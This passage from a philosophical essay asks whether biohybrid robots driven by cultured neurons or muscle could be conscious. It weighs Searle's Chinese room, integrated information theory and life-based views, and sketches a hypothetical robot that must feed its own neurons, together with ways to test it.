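The fungal robot has the most untested entries partly because its builders wanted to know whether a fungal signal could drive a machine, and they could find that out without starving the fungus.

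These machines also tend not to combine neurons with behavior that helps their tissue survive. The hybrot and DishBrain used neurons for control, but the results did not affect whether the neurons survived. The fish is the best example of movement that benefits the tissue, and it has no neurons. The crawler has both neurons and muscle, and it would be useful to know whether its spontaneous movements make the muscle last longer.

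### Muscle that gets stronger and heals

This verdict may seem too harsh, since activity changes living tissue. Muscle, unlike an electric motor, can get stronger with use. If use strengthens a robot's muscle, then the robot's movements help to maintain the robot.

There is good evidence that exercise affects engineered muscle. Raman and colleagues found that the muscle in their light-driven walkers adapted when they used flashes of light to exercise it. The fish and the swimmer with a spring-shaped skeleton, whose muscles exercise themselves, also suggest that movement helps. But the comparison with fish that had muscle on only one side doesn't isolate exercise, because the second sheet of muscle also changed how the fish swam. That change might have helped partly by moving more fresh fluid past the cells, for example.

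Robotics papers mention healing more often than they test it. *Multi-actuator light-controlled biological robots*, for instance, lists self-healing among the advantages of living components. The best evidence comes from muscle tissue that researchers injured on purpose. In 2014, Nenad Bursac's group at Duke University grew muscle that contained its own stem cells, injured it with a toxin and found that it could regenerate in the dish. In 2017, Raman and colleagues mechanically damaged the kind of muscle that drives their walkers. It recovered its full function within two days, but with the help of a treatment they had developed.

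Given these results, the robotic fish meets part of the first test. If it stopped swimming, its muscle might well deteriorate faster, so what it does affects the state of its tissue.

However, where the robot goes has little effect on how much the muscle benefits from exercise. A biohybrid fish that swims in circles gets about as much exercise as one that swims toward something useful, and a muscle that contracts while clamped to a bench may get some benefit too. Most muscle-driven robots also don't control when they exercise, because the commands come from outside.

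Exercise doesn't solve the energy problem either. Muscle gets its energy from sugar in the fluid around it, and repair uses that sugar too, as well as raw materials for new proteins. People supply the fluid, although *Bioinspired Intelligent Soft Robotics* describes biohybrid machines as able to operate fully autonomously, in contrast to actuators that depend on external power sources such as batteries. A stronger rat can use its strength to find the extra food its muscles need, but a stronger swimming robot uses up its fluid faster, and someone has to replace it.

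Neuron cultures that learn to avoid stimulation may do something similar. They change their connections so that their firing ends the pulses. If the pulses were harmful, the network would be protecting itself by acting on its surroundings, and it would partly pass the first test.

The pulses in these experiments may not have been harmful, though, since researchers choose stimulation that the cells can tolerate. Some stimulation may even help a culture, because background pulses can reduce its network-wide bursts. Simulated networks, which have no cells to protect, also learn to end stimulation. And ending the pulses, like exercise, brings the culture no food. The evidence shows that a network can reorganize around its inputs, but not that it does so to survive.

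### Patients, infants and yellow fluid

Animals often depend on others to stay alive, so it may seem unfair to treat a robot's dependence as evidence that it isn't conscious. A conscious patient who depends on a ventilator and a feeding tube may also fail the second test, so failing it can't by itself rule out consciousness.

Unlike a culture, the patient on a ventilator still carries out most of the functions that keep her alive. The ventilator moves air, but her lungs pass the oxygen into her blood, her kidneys adjust the salt in her body fluids, and her immune system fights infection. A culture depends on the incubator, the lid and whoever changes the fluid for those functions. This is only a difference of degree, though. A dialysis machine can take over from failing kidneys, and a heart-lung machine can take over from the heart and lungs. We wouldn't think a patient became a worse candidate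 for experience each time a doctor added a machine.

A more important difference is that her brain still receives information about her body, even though life support has taken over some of what her brain would otherwise do for it. If carbon dioxide builds up in her blood, cells in her brainstem detect it, and she may feel desperately short of breath even though she can't breathe in. The hybrot's neurons received pulses about a robot's position. An individual neuron reacts if the fluid around it becomes too acidic, but the network had no organs to monitor and no breathing to control. Its incubator did a job the culture had never had the means to do, rather than replacing a lost ability as a ventilator does.

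This difference matters a great deal on Seth's view, though it may matter less to someone who thinks that self-producing cells are enough.

Newborn babies are a different case, because they can act on a shortage even though they can't feed themselves. A hungry baby cries, somebody brings milk, and she stops crying once she is full. Her crying depends on her body's condition and helps to correct it, so she passes the second test.

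Something similar happens with a dish of neurons. As the cells release waste, the fluid turns yellow, and a technician notices and replaces it. The tissue's condition prompts a person to correct it, as the baby's does. But the fluid would still turn yellow if the neurons never fired, and the robot plays no part. A hybrot that drove to the technician whenever its fluid turned yellow would be more like the baby, provided that its neurons, rather than a colour sensor and some code, sent it there.

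## Does a robot body give living neurons understanding or experience?

Nobody has built a hybrot that acts to get its neurons fed when they need it. But some builders of neuron-controlled robots thought the neurons might be aware, or might become aware in a larger robot. Their reasons did not depend on whether the robot kept itself alive.

### Enough human neurons

Kevin Warwick, who led the Reading project, first made a case for conscious robots in 2010 and repeated it briefly in *The disappearing human–machine divide* (Warwick, 2013). He says that people who doubt a computer could be conscious have mostly pointed to the differences between neurons and silicon, which don't apply to a robot with cultured human neurons. Some of these people, among whom he counts the philosopher John Searle, think consciousness emerges from enough human neurons with enough connections between them. If they're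 right, a robot with enough human neurons could be conscious. Warwick adds that anyone who denies this needs a reason that wouldn't also exclude some people. A robot's wheels can't be the reason, for example, because some people have no legs and get around on wheels.

Warwick was writing about future robots. The Reading cultures contained 100,000 to 150,000 rat neurons in a flat layer, and he estimated that a three-dimensional culture would have about 30 million. A square layer of 100,000 neurons has about 316 on each side, and a cube with 316 on each side has roughly 30 million. By his figure of 100 billion neurons, a human brain has more than 3,000 times as many. He expected cultures to reach billions of neurons eventually, and asked whether a robot with as many human neurons as a person should have similar rights.

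The argument works against someone whose only objection to conscious machines is that they're made of silicon. But the number of neurons can't be what matters most. The cerebellum contains about 69 billion of our roughly 86 billion neurons, and people born without one have trouble with movement and speech but are plainly conscious. General anaesthesia removes consciousness without removing any neurons. So it must matter how the neurons are arranged and what they are doing. Searle thought that the brain's neurons cause consciousness, but not that any large, well-connected collection of neurons would.

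Warwick's observations were much more modest than his forecast. The culture often responded to a wall as expected, but it sometimes failed to respond and sometimes produced a motor signal when it had received no pulse. Warwick says that we "cannot tell but merely guess" whether it was "intentionally" making a different decision. That's fair, but spontaneous firing is a better guess than intention. Dissociated cultures fire without stimulation, and the robot turned whenever the output electrode registered activity, so we would expect some unexplained turns even if the neurons intended nothing. Warwick also reports that the robot got better at avoiding walls as its habitual pathways strengthened, though he thinks the change probably depended partly on temperature, humidity and how the cells had settled in the dish.

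### Potter's "sense of self"

Steve Potter's best-known remarks about awareness come from Brandon Keim's article "It's Alive(ish)" (Wired News, 1 August 2006). *Ecco l’animatico* (2006), a post on an Italian bioethics blog, quoted them the next day. Keim summarized Potter as saying that the cultures have "a certain amount of awareness". Potter himself said that, because the networks are so interconnected, "they have some sense of what is going in themselves". He added that his group could feed a culture's activity back to it, to mediate its "sense of self".

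Researchers can observe that neurons in a dish send spikes to one another and that a computer can return their activity to them as stimulation, but the "sense" is an inference. A microphone next to its own loudspeaker also picks up what the system has just produced, and we don't think it senses itself. Keim expected the next animats to have a keener sense of self, but Potter described a plan for the sensory result of one behaviour to trigger the next, which a chain of reflexes could do.

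Potter also told Keim that the cultures' network-wide bursts might mean they were asleep, in a kind of epileptic state, or stuck at an early stage of development. People usually lose consciousness in deep sleep and in seizures that spread across the whole brain, so the article doesn't seem to claim firmly that the cultures were awake and aware. In 2002 Potter had told MIT Technology Review that the hybrot's "brain" was "definitely developing", but any young culture develops as its cells grow and connect.

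### The Chinese room

Slawomir Nasuto, who also worked on the Reading robot, came to a very different conclusion from Warwick's. In *Of (zombie) mice and animats*, he and Bishop argue that such a robot understands nothing about what it is doing. They start from a thought experiment that Searle published in 1980.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him a story and some questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back, going only by their shapes. His answers look like a native speaker's, but he has no idea what the story is about. A computer running the same rules would have nothing he lacks. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding, or for what philosophers call intentionality, the way a thought can be about something, such as a hamburger.

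One response, the robot reply, is to give the program a body. With a camera and arms, perhaps the symbol for "hamburger" could get its meaning from its connection with actual hamburgers. Searle answered that the camera's readings would reach him as more symbols, and that some of the symbols he passed out would move the robot's arms without his knowing it. Nasuto and Bishop agree, and say that if sensors and a computer were enough for understanding, we would have to say that a modern car understands.

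A neuron-controlled robot looks harder to dismiss, because living cells replace part of the rule book. Nasuto and Bishop report that the Reading cultures had several kinds of working synapses, including ones that use acetylcholine, a chemical that neuroscientists associate with attention and working memory. They also report that the connections developed from a random pattern towards one resembling the cortex. They infer that the tissue could in principle support abilities such as attention and working memory if it were suitably embedded.

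They think it isn't, and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Following formal rules isn't enough for understanding.
2. Adding sensors and motors doesn't help, because they only provide more signals for the rules to correlate.
3. A system can understand the world only if it relates what happens outside to its own bodily states and needs.
4. An animat doesn't have a body that gives it such needs.
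5. The rules that connect its neurons to the robot come from an experimenter, and they are arbitrary from the point of view of the tissue's biology.
6. So animats, as people currently build them, don't understand anything they do.

The first step is Searle's, and *Zombie mouse in a Chinese room*, by Nasuto, Bishop and colleagues, acknowledges that its conclusion depends on that step. Many philosophers reject the step because they think the whole room might understand Chinese even though the man inside doesn't. Searle replied that he could memorize the rule book, do everything in his head, and still not understand a word of Chinese.

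### "Are you hungry?"

To show why bodily needs matter, Nasuto and Bishop imagine the people outside asking Searle in Chinese, "Are you hungry?" The rule book may let him answer questions about a man in a restaurant, but it doesn't connect any Chinese symbol with his own hunger. If the people outside locked the door and waited, he would starve, because he couldn't ask for food in the only language they accept.

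Hunger is a good example of what the rules leave out. But a robot can have a battery gauge and a rule that makes it display "I'm hungry" when the charge falls below 10 percent, and its answer would then depend on its internal state. Nasuto and Bishop would say that the gauge is just another sensor and the reading just another symbol. If so, the rules must leave out something about what hunger is in an animal, where a shortage of food changes the condition of every cell and moves the animal to act, and not just information about the machine's internal state.

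They take their account of a proper body from Diego Cosmelli and Evan Thompson, who wrote about a brain kept alive in a vat while a supercomputer supplied it with normal nerve signals. Cosmelli and Thompson argued that a vat able to do this would have to be a substitute body, one that regulated itself and was subject to the brain's control. They located consciousness in "dense couplings between neuronal and extraneuronal systems", such as those between a brain and the heart, lungs and hormones it regulates. A neuron-controlled robot has a vat, which is a heated dish of nutrients, but its neurons control only its wheels.

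### The zombie mouse

Nasuto and Bishop think that even if the neurons had a complete living body, the robot wouldn't understand a task imposed by an experimenter. They use experiments on rodents to explain why.

In 2002, John Chapin and colleagues put electrodes in rats' brains, some in the area that receives signals from the whiskers and one in a pathway involved in reward. A pulse to the whisker area was the cue to turn, and if the rat turned, it received a pulse to the reward pathway. After several days of training, people could steer the rats by remote control and make them climb. This worked only because the rats wanted the reward, and they refused commands that seemed dangerous.

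In a 2007 experiment that didn't rely on what the animal wanted, Karl Deisseroth's group used optogenetics to stimulate a mouse's right motor cortex, and the mouse kept turning left until they switched off the light. Nasuto and Bishop imagine a more precise version, in which light drives a mouse's brain through whatever patterns make it press levers that spell out correct answers, in Chinese, to questions about a story. They argue that this "zombie mouse" wouldn't understand the story, even though it has a working body. If even a mouse wouldn't, they say, we shouldn't expect understanding from a dish of neurons trained in a similar way.

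Nasuto and colleagues think the problem is the order of causes. A mouse normally walks to its food because it is hungry, whereas the zombie mouse walks because of the light and gets hungry as a result. They compare the zombie mouse to a person with alien hand syndrome, who watches her own arm do something she didn't intend and knows no more about why than an onlooker does.

This seems right about understanding Chinese, but the mouse is still conscious. As the light makes it turn in circles, it presumably sees the cage go past and may feel dizzy. A system can therefore have experiences without understanding a task that people impose on it, and the same could be true of a neuron culture. To conclude that cultured neurons feel nothing, we would need Cosmelli and Thompson's separate claim that consciousness requires a self-regulating body.

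It's also unclear how much an imposed task weakens the case for understanding. A guide dog stops at kerbs because a trainer decided it should, and kerbs have nothing to do with a dog's metabolism. Nasuto and Bishop could reply that the trainer works through things the dog already wants, such as food and praise, while cultured neurons have no obvious wants. But when a culture changes its connections until its firing ends a train of pulses, the change follows from how its synapses work, so the experimenter's rule isn't completely arbitrary for the tissue.

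Nasuto and colleagues go further and describe both animats and remote-controlled rats as formal computational systems, because someone outside the system gives their activity its meaning. This is hard to accept in the rat's case, because its brain is also controlling its breathing and following smells. Those activities don't become formal computations when the experimenter adds a few commands. A culture does much less besides the experimenter's task, but it also has activity that nobody imposed.

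### Is living tissue enough for Searle?

Searle called his position biological naturalism, decades before Seth used the term. He held that brains cause minds through their biology, and that a machine would need causal powers equivalent to a brain's to have a mind. Teixeira (2021), in *Uma nota sobre o argumento do quarto chinês de John Searle*, argues that the Reading robots are a problem for this view because they are partly symbol-processing machines and partly alive, so they might be conscious by Searle's own standard. Teixeira says that if we put such a robot in the Chinese room, Searle's argument fails even if consciousness depends on living matter.

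Teixeira's main example is more ambitious than anything at Reading. In it, a donor lets doctors send millions of tiny electrodes through an artery into the capillaries of the brain, where they record its activity. After the donor dies, the brain goes into a vat and the electrodes connect it to a robot body. Teixeira thinks this brain would keep its memories and its ability to understand, but he admits that culturing a brain in a vat is still hypothetical.

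Teixeira uses a joke of Daniel Dennett's to answer the objection that a mind is spread through the whole body. If it were, a surgeon reattaching a severed hand would have to anaesthetize the hand as well as the patient. The joke counts against the idea that each body part contains some of the mind, but Cosmelli and Thompson don't claim that. They say that a brain needs a body to regulate, which is compatible with a severed hand feeling nothing.

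Searle could agree that the donor's brain in Teixeira's example understands and still keep his position, because that brain has both living tissue and the organization that produced a mind. In his 1980 paper he said that an artificial machine with a nervous system sufficiently like ours could think. A dissociated culture has the tissue without that organization. Heart cells beat in a dish, but they can't pump blood until something arranges them into chambers with valves. Searle can say that neurons in a dish similarly lack the organization needed for understanding, and Teixeira's example of a whole human brain doesn't show otherwise.

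A simpler difficulty with putting a living brain in the Chinese room is that the room already contains Searle's. His brain has the right material and organization, and he still doesn't understand Chinese by following the rules. A cultured brain that followed the same rules would do no better. If it did understand Chinese, that would be because of something other than the rules, which is what Searle was trying to show.

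Teixeira does have a good reply to anyone who thinks that no artificial machine could ever be conscious. He also points out that Searle never explained which features of a brain's organization give it the power to produce a mind, so we can't use Searle's view to work out how brain-like a culture would have to become to produce one.

### Theories that don't require life

In other theories, life isn't what matters, so the question of which living tissue counts doesn't arise. These theories have quite different implications for a culture with and without a robot. Rouleau and Levin discuss hybrots directly, but the other entries below are inferences, because the theories weren't designed for these robots.

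| View | Culture by itself | Culture connected to a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rouleau and Levin | Might be sentient, but gives us little behaviour to judge by | Still unknown, though we can test its behaviour |
| Computational functionalism | Conscious only if it performs the right computations | The same, but the robot could give it more to compute, and the electronics could be part of the conscious system |
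| Integrated information theory | Probably has at least a little experience | Much the same, unless the feedback changes its connections |

A function is multiply realizable if different systems can carry it out in different ways, and substrate-independent if it doesn't need any particular material. Addition has both properties, since a person can add with beads and a calculator with transistors. Rouleau and Levin think learning and decision-making do too, and that sentience may. On this view, living neurons have no special status in a robot, and replacing them with something else wouldn't necessarily remove any experience the robot had.

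They say that cells with sensory feedback and some way of acting show more goal-directed and anticipatory responses than cells without them. But they also say it "remains unknown" whether such systems have felt states, since the same responses could occur without any. They see the robot body mainly as a source of evidence, because researchers can now look in hybrots for behaviours such as place preference, which scientists use to infer feeling in animals. For example, a rat in pain that returns to the chamber where it once got a painkiller probably found the relief pleasant.

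That test would be hard to use on a hybrot because, unlike the rat's preference, the robot's behavior may depend on a decoding rule that someone can rewrite between trials. If the robot kept returning to one corner, a researcher would first have to check whether it still did so under a different rule.

Computational functionalists would first ask what the culture computes. Their answer to Searle, which Teixeira attributes to David Chalmers, is that a program on paper is like a recipe and a running program is like a cake. Searle is right that the recipe isn't a cake, but a running program is a physical process with effects of its own. If the right process is enough for consciousness, a culture could be conscious, and so could a computer that copied the culture accurately.

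For a functionalist, the process that produces consciousness is presumably more complicated than turning away from a wall. According to global workspace theory, a popular account that functionalists often adopt, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialized systems at once, such as those for memory, planning and speech. A burst of activity in a culture resembles this broadcast in that it reaches nearly every neuron, but it carries very little information, and the culture has no specialized systems to use it. Such systems might develop if the culture controlled a robot with several senses and several tasks, but this has not been shown in any existing robot. If interesting computation did appear, a functionalist would also have to consider whether the neurons or the computer performed it.

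Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, is about physical cause and effect instead of computation. It identifies consciousness with integrated information, written Φ, which measures how much a system does as a whole that its parts don't do separately. In a much simplified example, two cells are each either on or off. If each cell copies the other's last state and you look at only one cell, you can only guess at random what it will do next. Treating the cells separately therefore loses two bits of information, one for each cell. If each cell instead copies its own last state, treating them separately loses nothing, and Φ is zero.

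Neurons in a culture influence one another in loops, so a culture probably has some Φ even when nothing is connected to it. The theory also says that when systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. The culture's neurons have many connections with each other but reach the robot through only a few electrodes, so the conscious system would probably be the culture, or some part of it, and wouldn't include the robot's wheels. A robot could still raise or lower the culture's Φ indirectly, because feedback can change the strength of many connections between the neurons.

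If an engineer replaced the culture with an exact simulation on an ordinary computer, the robot would drive just as before. A functionalist who thought the culture was conscious should think the simulation is too, provided it copied the relevant computations. Tononi and Christof Koch would say the simulation has almost no consciousness, because each transistor in a digital computer depends on only a few others, whatever program is running.

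Φ is impractical to calculate exactly for more than a handful of elements, so researchers can't work it out for thousands of neurons. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large, regular grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain, and Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Anyone who finds this absurd has less reason to trust the theory when it implies that a dish of neurons has experiences.

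### The case against organoid consciousness

Croxford and Bayne (2024), in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, try to settle a similar question without choosing a complete theory. They argue that any adequate theory must accept that consciousness depends on having a body and on representations, which are internal states that stand for something. Brain organoids that receive no sensory input and cannot act meet neither condition, so Croxford and Bayne don't consider them plausible candidates. They accept that some other kinds of organoid may call for caution.

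If this argument is right, it applies at least as well to a small dissociated culture with nothing attached. Its neurons may be very active, but their activity wouldn't be about anything. One objection is that dreamers are conscious while largely cut off from their surroundings. A defender of the argument can answer that dreamers learned to represent the world through years of seeing and moving, which a culture that has always lived in a dish has never done.

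A robot body gives a culture of living neurons sensors and a way to act. Whether that counts as having a body depends on why understanding or experience would require one. A wheeled robot provides some of what is needed if a body matters because it lets a system explore and affect its surroundings, but almost none if a body matters because a brain has to keep it alive.

A more interesting question is whether the culture represented anything. In the Reading robot, a wall usually led to spikes at the output electrode, so the spikes carried information about walls. That isn't enough for representation, since smoke carries information about fire without representing it. Many philosophers think that a representation must also be capable of being wrong. When the output neurons fired and the robot turned in open space, the culture had mistakenly represented a wall from the engineer's point of view,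 because she had assigned that meaning to the spikes. But nothing in the culture itself made the spikes wrong, and the same firing would have been correct under a different decoding rule.

Learning could change this. If a culture strengthens a connection because firing through it has ended stimulation in the past, that firing now has a function within the culture, one it can fail to perform. This might be enough for a very simple kind of representation. But the firing would represent something about the stimulation pulses, and it would represent a wall only if walls and pulses had reliably occurred together during training.

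A culture that met both of Croxford and Bayne's constraints might still feel nothing, because they propose the constraints as necessary for consciousness, not sufficient.

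## What would make a biohybrid robot a stronger candidate, and how could anyone tell?

A stronger candidate would have living neurons that steer it toward the things those neurons need. In the robots built so far, living neurons may steer the robot, or movement may benefit the tissue, but no robot clearly combines the two. Engineers have built or proposed many of the parts needed for one that does, mostly in separate projects, some of which used no living tissue.

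### Regulation without life

In 2000 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo simulated wheeled robots, each with two light sensors and a small artificial neural network. He bred them with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly copied and altered the robots that were best at driving toward lamps and keeping the activity of their artificial neurons within a set range. If a neuron's activity left the range, its connections changed until the activity returned.

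Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors, which made the robots drive away from the lamps. The robots hadn't evolved to handle this, but the swap pushed the activity of some neurons out of range, which made their connections change. Some of the robots eventually began to approach lamps again. During their evolution, approaching lamps had gone together with stable activity, so restoring the stability tended to restore the behaviour.

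This resembles an animal changing its behavior to protect its internal balance. However, the range was just a number in a program, and a neuron that stayed outside it for hours would not have been harmed, so the robots lost nothing if they failed to regulate themselves.

In a 2019 article on "feeling machines", the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed robots made of soft materials with sensors throughout. Such a robot could detect pressure or a tear in its own body and learn which events usually come before damage. Man and Damasio expected these machines to show "equivalents to feeling" and to be useful for studying consciousness.

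A soft robot of this kind could be harmed. But if its computer is protected inside a metal box, a tear in the robot's skin reaches the computer only as a sensor reading, and a programmer has to decide that the reading is bad. In a rat, by contrast, falling blood sugar affects the same neurons that respond to it.

Seth accepts part of Man and Damasio's idea. He says a physical robot's need for energy and an intact structure could give it real, though non-biological, homeostasis and allostasis, but it still wouldn't have autopoiesis.

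### A robot that ran on dead flies

Researchers in Bristol had already built a robot that got its energy from food. Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues (2006), in *Energetically autonomous robots*, describe EcoBot-II, a disc 27 centimetres across with eight microbial fuel cells around its rim. Each fuel cell contained bacteria from sewage sludge. The robot worked like this:

1. A person put a dead fly into each fuel cell, and the bacteria began to digest it.
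2. Digestion released electrons. Some reached an electrode, either directly from the bacteria or through chemicals the bacteria produced.
3. The electrons flowed through a circuit to a second electrode, which was open to the air. There they combined with oxygen and hydrogen ions to form water.
4. The current slowly charged a bank of capacitors. When the stored energy reached an upper threshold, a circuit released it to the motors, a thermometer and a radio transmitter.
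5. The robot rolled a few centimetres toward a lamp and transmitted the temperature. When the stored energy fell to a lower threshold, it stopped to recharge.

In *Artificial symbiosis*, Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues report that the robot took about six hours to cover 50 centimetres, moving for two or three seconds at a time and waiting an average of 14 minutes between moves.

Melhuish and colleagues burned dried flies and measured the heat to find out how much energy the robot was getting. One fly contained about 88 joules, so eight contained 701. In a 264-hour run, the robot made 150 moves using 9.5 joules, which is about 0.06 joules per move and 1.35 percent of the energy in the eight flies. They also write that the robot moved about every 14 minutes for 12 days, but this would have required more than 1,200 moves. The 14-minute figure must come from the shorter runs, because the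 robot averaged one move every hour and three-quarters in the long run.

EcoBot-II couldn't find food, and the lamp it approached didn't provide any. People also had to moisten its outer electrodes. *EcoBot-III* (Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues, 2010) describes a successor that collected its own food and water. According to Popular Science's *Self-Sustaining Robot Equipped with New Artificial Gut Eats, and Excretes* (2010), the robot moved to a dispenser of partly processed sewage, divided the sewage among 48 fuel cells and expelled its waste once a day. Scientific American explains that the waste would otherwise have poisoned the microbes. EcoBot-III ran for seven days before a mechanical failure that people had to fix.

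Row-bot, a later swimming robot, fed more simply. It opened its mouth, swam forward to take in fresh water and digested for three minutes. IEEE Spectrum reports that each cycle moved it about 20 centimetres, used 1.8 joules and left about one joule to spare.

These robots connect behaviour with survival much more closely than the neuron-controlled ones do. If EcoBot-III had failed to reach its dispenser, its bacteria would have run short of food and the robot would have lost power. Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues (2005), in *EcoBot-II*, called the earlier robot "an artificial agent with a natural metabolism". That fairly describes its power source, but the bacteria's metabolism only built more bacteria and didn't repair the robot's parts.

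The controller was conventional. EcoBot-II had two light sensors cross-connected to two motors, and an electronic circuit, described in UWE Bristol's *Energy Autonomy*, switched the power on and off. EcoBot therefore reversed the hybrot's arrangement, with a living power supply and a non-living controller. Most people wouldn't think that EcoBot-III felt hungry when its sewage ran low. If they're right, a robot needs more than a link between behaviour and survival to feel hunger, and on Seth's view the obvious missing part is a living system that senses the shortage and responds to it.

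### An organoid connected to muscle

Tetsuka and Hirano propose a robot with a more promising controller, a brain organoid. A wireless electrode array would connect the organoid to the robot's surroundings in a closed loop, and a program would decode the organoid's activity into commands for several living muscles.

They describe this as a future direction and are clear about what engineers can't yet do:

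- No wireless array can yet record from and stimulate an organoid at many points, reliably and for a long time. Most current experiments use wires. A wireless version would need enough power and data capacity, as well as packaging that survives in fluid without harming the tissue.
- Fixed encoding and decoding rules would gradually stop working, because an organoid's responses change as it matures and as stimulation alters its connections. Engineers would need rules that adapt.
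- Muscle-driven robots still produce little force and are hard to scale up.

Tetsuka and Hirano therefore expect early versions to control something simple, such as how fast the robot moves in different surroundings.

The proposed robot would connect living neurons and muscle in one loop with the outside world. But the organoid would receive information about the robot's surroundings, not about its supply of food or oxygen, and the design doesn't require the robot to feed its tissue.

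Barros and colleagues imagine a different division of labour, in which a neuron culture and an AI program steer a robot together. The neurons would process signals about touch and slipping, while the AI would plan the route and keep the robot within its energy limits. On Seth's view, leaving energy management to the part that isn't alive would probably make the robot a weaker candidate for consciousness than one whose neurons did the job.

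### A robot that has to feed its own neurons

Imagine instead a small swimming robot in a warm, sterile tank. It carries neurons and muscle in a chamber with one millilitre of fluid. The tank contains no sugar except at a few feeding stations, which release a harmless chemical that the robot can detect. When the robot docks at a station, fresh fluid flows into its chamber.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that swimming lowers the chamber's sugar level by 1 millimole per litre an hour, and that the neurons begin to fail when the level falls below 1. The nearest station is an hour's swim away. If the robot sets off when the level reaches 2, it arrives with its neurons about to fail. If it sets off at 3, it arrives with 2 and has another hour to find a different station if the first is empty. Leaving at 3 would be a simple case of allostasis, because the robot would act before the shortage became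 dangerous.

The neurons could receive information about their sugar supply in two ways. In the first, an electronic meter would measure the sugar, and a program would stimulate the neurons when the level fell. This is easy to build, but the information would reach the neurons through a code that somebody had invented, as information about the ball did in DishBrain.

Alternatively, the neurons could sense the sugar themselves. Some neurons in an animal's hypothalamus, a region that helps control hunger, fire more when glucose falls. An engineer could grow such cells in the robot and let them form synapses with the neurons that steer it. Then the shortage itself would change the controller's activity. This is much closer to what Seth and Lane have in mind, although a program might still have to translate the station's chemical signal.

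The robot should also respond to stations differently when it needs food. One simple rule would be:

strength of turn = (5 − sugar level) × (chemical on the left − chemical on the right)

A positive number means a turn to the left. If the chemical measures 4 on the left and 3 on the right, a robot with a full supply has a turn strength of 0, so it swims past the station. It turns toward the station with a strength of 2 when its sugar level is 3, and with a strength of 3 when its sugar level is 2.

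Here is how a robot with sugar-sensing neurons would do on the five conditions from the life-based theories:

| Condition | Does the robot meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Living material in the relevant parts | Yes | Living neurons sense the sugar and steer |
| Self-production | Only in the cells | The frame, chamber and electronics can't renew themselves |
| Survival depends on behaviour | Yes | The cells starve if the robot doesn't reach a station |
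| Living controller senses and regulates the body | Yes, for sugar | The tank still controls temperature and keeps out microbes |
| Body's condition affects perception and action | Yes, in a simple form | Low sugar strengthens the response to a station |

The hybrot met only the first of these. The new robot would still rely on people to fill the stations, as a pet rat does to fill its bowl.

Self-production is the hardest condition to meet. An engineer could replace the plastic frame with living tissue, and perhaps the chamber with living skin, but each replacement would make the machine less of a biohybrid robot. A robot that produced all its own parts would have no engineered components, and "designed organism" would be a more natural name for it.

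The robot would also meet the last condition in a very simple way, since one line of arithmetic describes how sugar changes its steering. A bacterium does something comparable when hunger changes which chemicals it swims toward. Anyone who doubts that bacteria have experiences will want more, such as neurons that combine several needs with memories of different places.

### Checking that the neurons do the regulating

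If somebody built this robot and it reliably reached a station in time, that wouldn't show that the neurons had regulated the sugar, since a program might have done most of the regulating. It would show even less about whether the robot had experiences. Seth says we have no reliable tests for consciousness beyond humans and perhaps some other animals. Researchers would have to adapt methods from animal experiments.

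Researchers could start with a lesion test, which removes or silences one part of a system to find out what it does. If the sugar-sensing neurons carry a light-sensitive protein that suppresses their firing, a lamp could silence them for a few minutes. The robot should then stop heading for stations when its sugar is low, although it can still swim. The researchers would also have to silence an equal number of other neurons for comparison, because losing any large group might disrupt the steering.

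A clear result from a lesion test would show which cells detect the shortage, but not that anything feels it, because a thermostat also stops responding to the cold if someone removes its thermometer.

Sham feeding would test whether the robot responds to nutrition or just to reaching a station. In rats, a tube drains food from the stomach before the animal can absorb much of it. The rat keeps eating for far longer than usual, which shows that tasting and swallowing aren't enough to end a meal. For the robot, a station could supply a mirror-image form of glucose that cells can't use. If the robot kept searching after it docked, its behaviour would depend on whether its cells had usable fuel. Researchers could also add real glucose directly to the chamber and see whether the search stopped.

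Low sugar affects every neuron, however, so it could make the whole culture more excitable. The robot would then swim more and come across stations more often, even if it weren't searching for them. Researchers could check for this by adding a second chemical unrelated to food. If the robot is searching for food, low sugar should increase its response to the stations' chemical much more than its response to the second one.

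### From regulation to feeling

Trade-offs between different needs are better evidence of feeling, at least in animals. In 1998 Márta Balaskó and Michel Cabanac reported giving iguanas a choice between staying under a warm lamp with ordinary food and crossing a cold enclosure to reach lettuce, which they prefer. The iguanas made the trip less often when the enclosure was colder. One explanation is that they compared the pleasure of lettuce with the discomfort of cold, and that feeling gives an animal a common scale for things otherwise hard to compare.

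The robot could face a similar choice if researchers put a feeding station under a lamp that heated its tissue. It should accept more heat when it was short of sugar. Researchers could also train it to approach a place where its neurons receive a reward, such as the predictable pulses that DishBrain's neurons received after a hit. If it left that place for food only when its sugar was low, its need for sugar would be competing with a goal that people had given it.

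But a common scale needn't involve feeling. A program could tell the robot to go to the station whenever twice the sugar shortage is greater than the heat, so that it would tolerate more heat as the shortage grew. An engineer who had read about the iguanas could easily write this rule. The iguana experiment is more persuasive because iguanas have brains related to ours, and nobody designed them to pass the test. A biohybrid robot falls in between. Its neurons are related to ours, and a trade-off that developed in connections nobody planned would be stronger evidence than one written into the program. Even then, neurons that were short of sugar might respond less to the rewarding pulses, so the robot could seem to choose food when the reward had stopped working.

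Recordings from the neurons might help distinguish between these possibilities and might also contain signs of consciousness. In 2013 Marcello Massimini's group sent magnetic pulses into people's brains and measured the complexity of the electrical response. The complexity was high when people were awake and low in deep sleep or under several anaesthetics. Researchers could make a similar measurement in a culture by using an electrode array to stimulate it and record how the activity spreads.

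Massimini's group could check its scores against people's reports of when they had been conscious, which is impossible with a culture. A complex response from a few thousand neurons might only mean that their connections are irregular. A score that separates waking from anaesthesia in a human brain therefore has no established meaning in a dish. Organoids raise the same problem. In 2019 Alysson Muotri's group reported that the electrical activity of brain organoids had come to resemble that of premature babies in some respects, but this similarity does not show that organoids have similar experiences.

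Researchers could also give the robot an anaesthetic. If it stopped seeking food, that would not prove it had lost consciousness, because ether also stops a Venus flytrap from closing.

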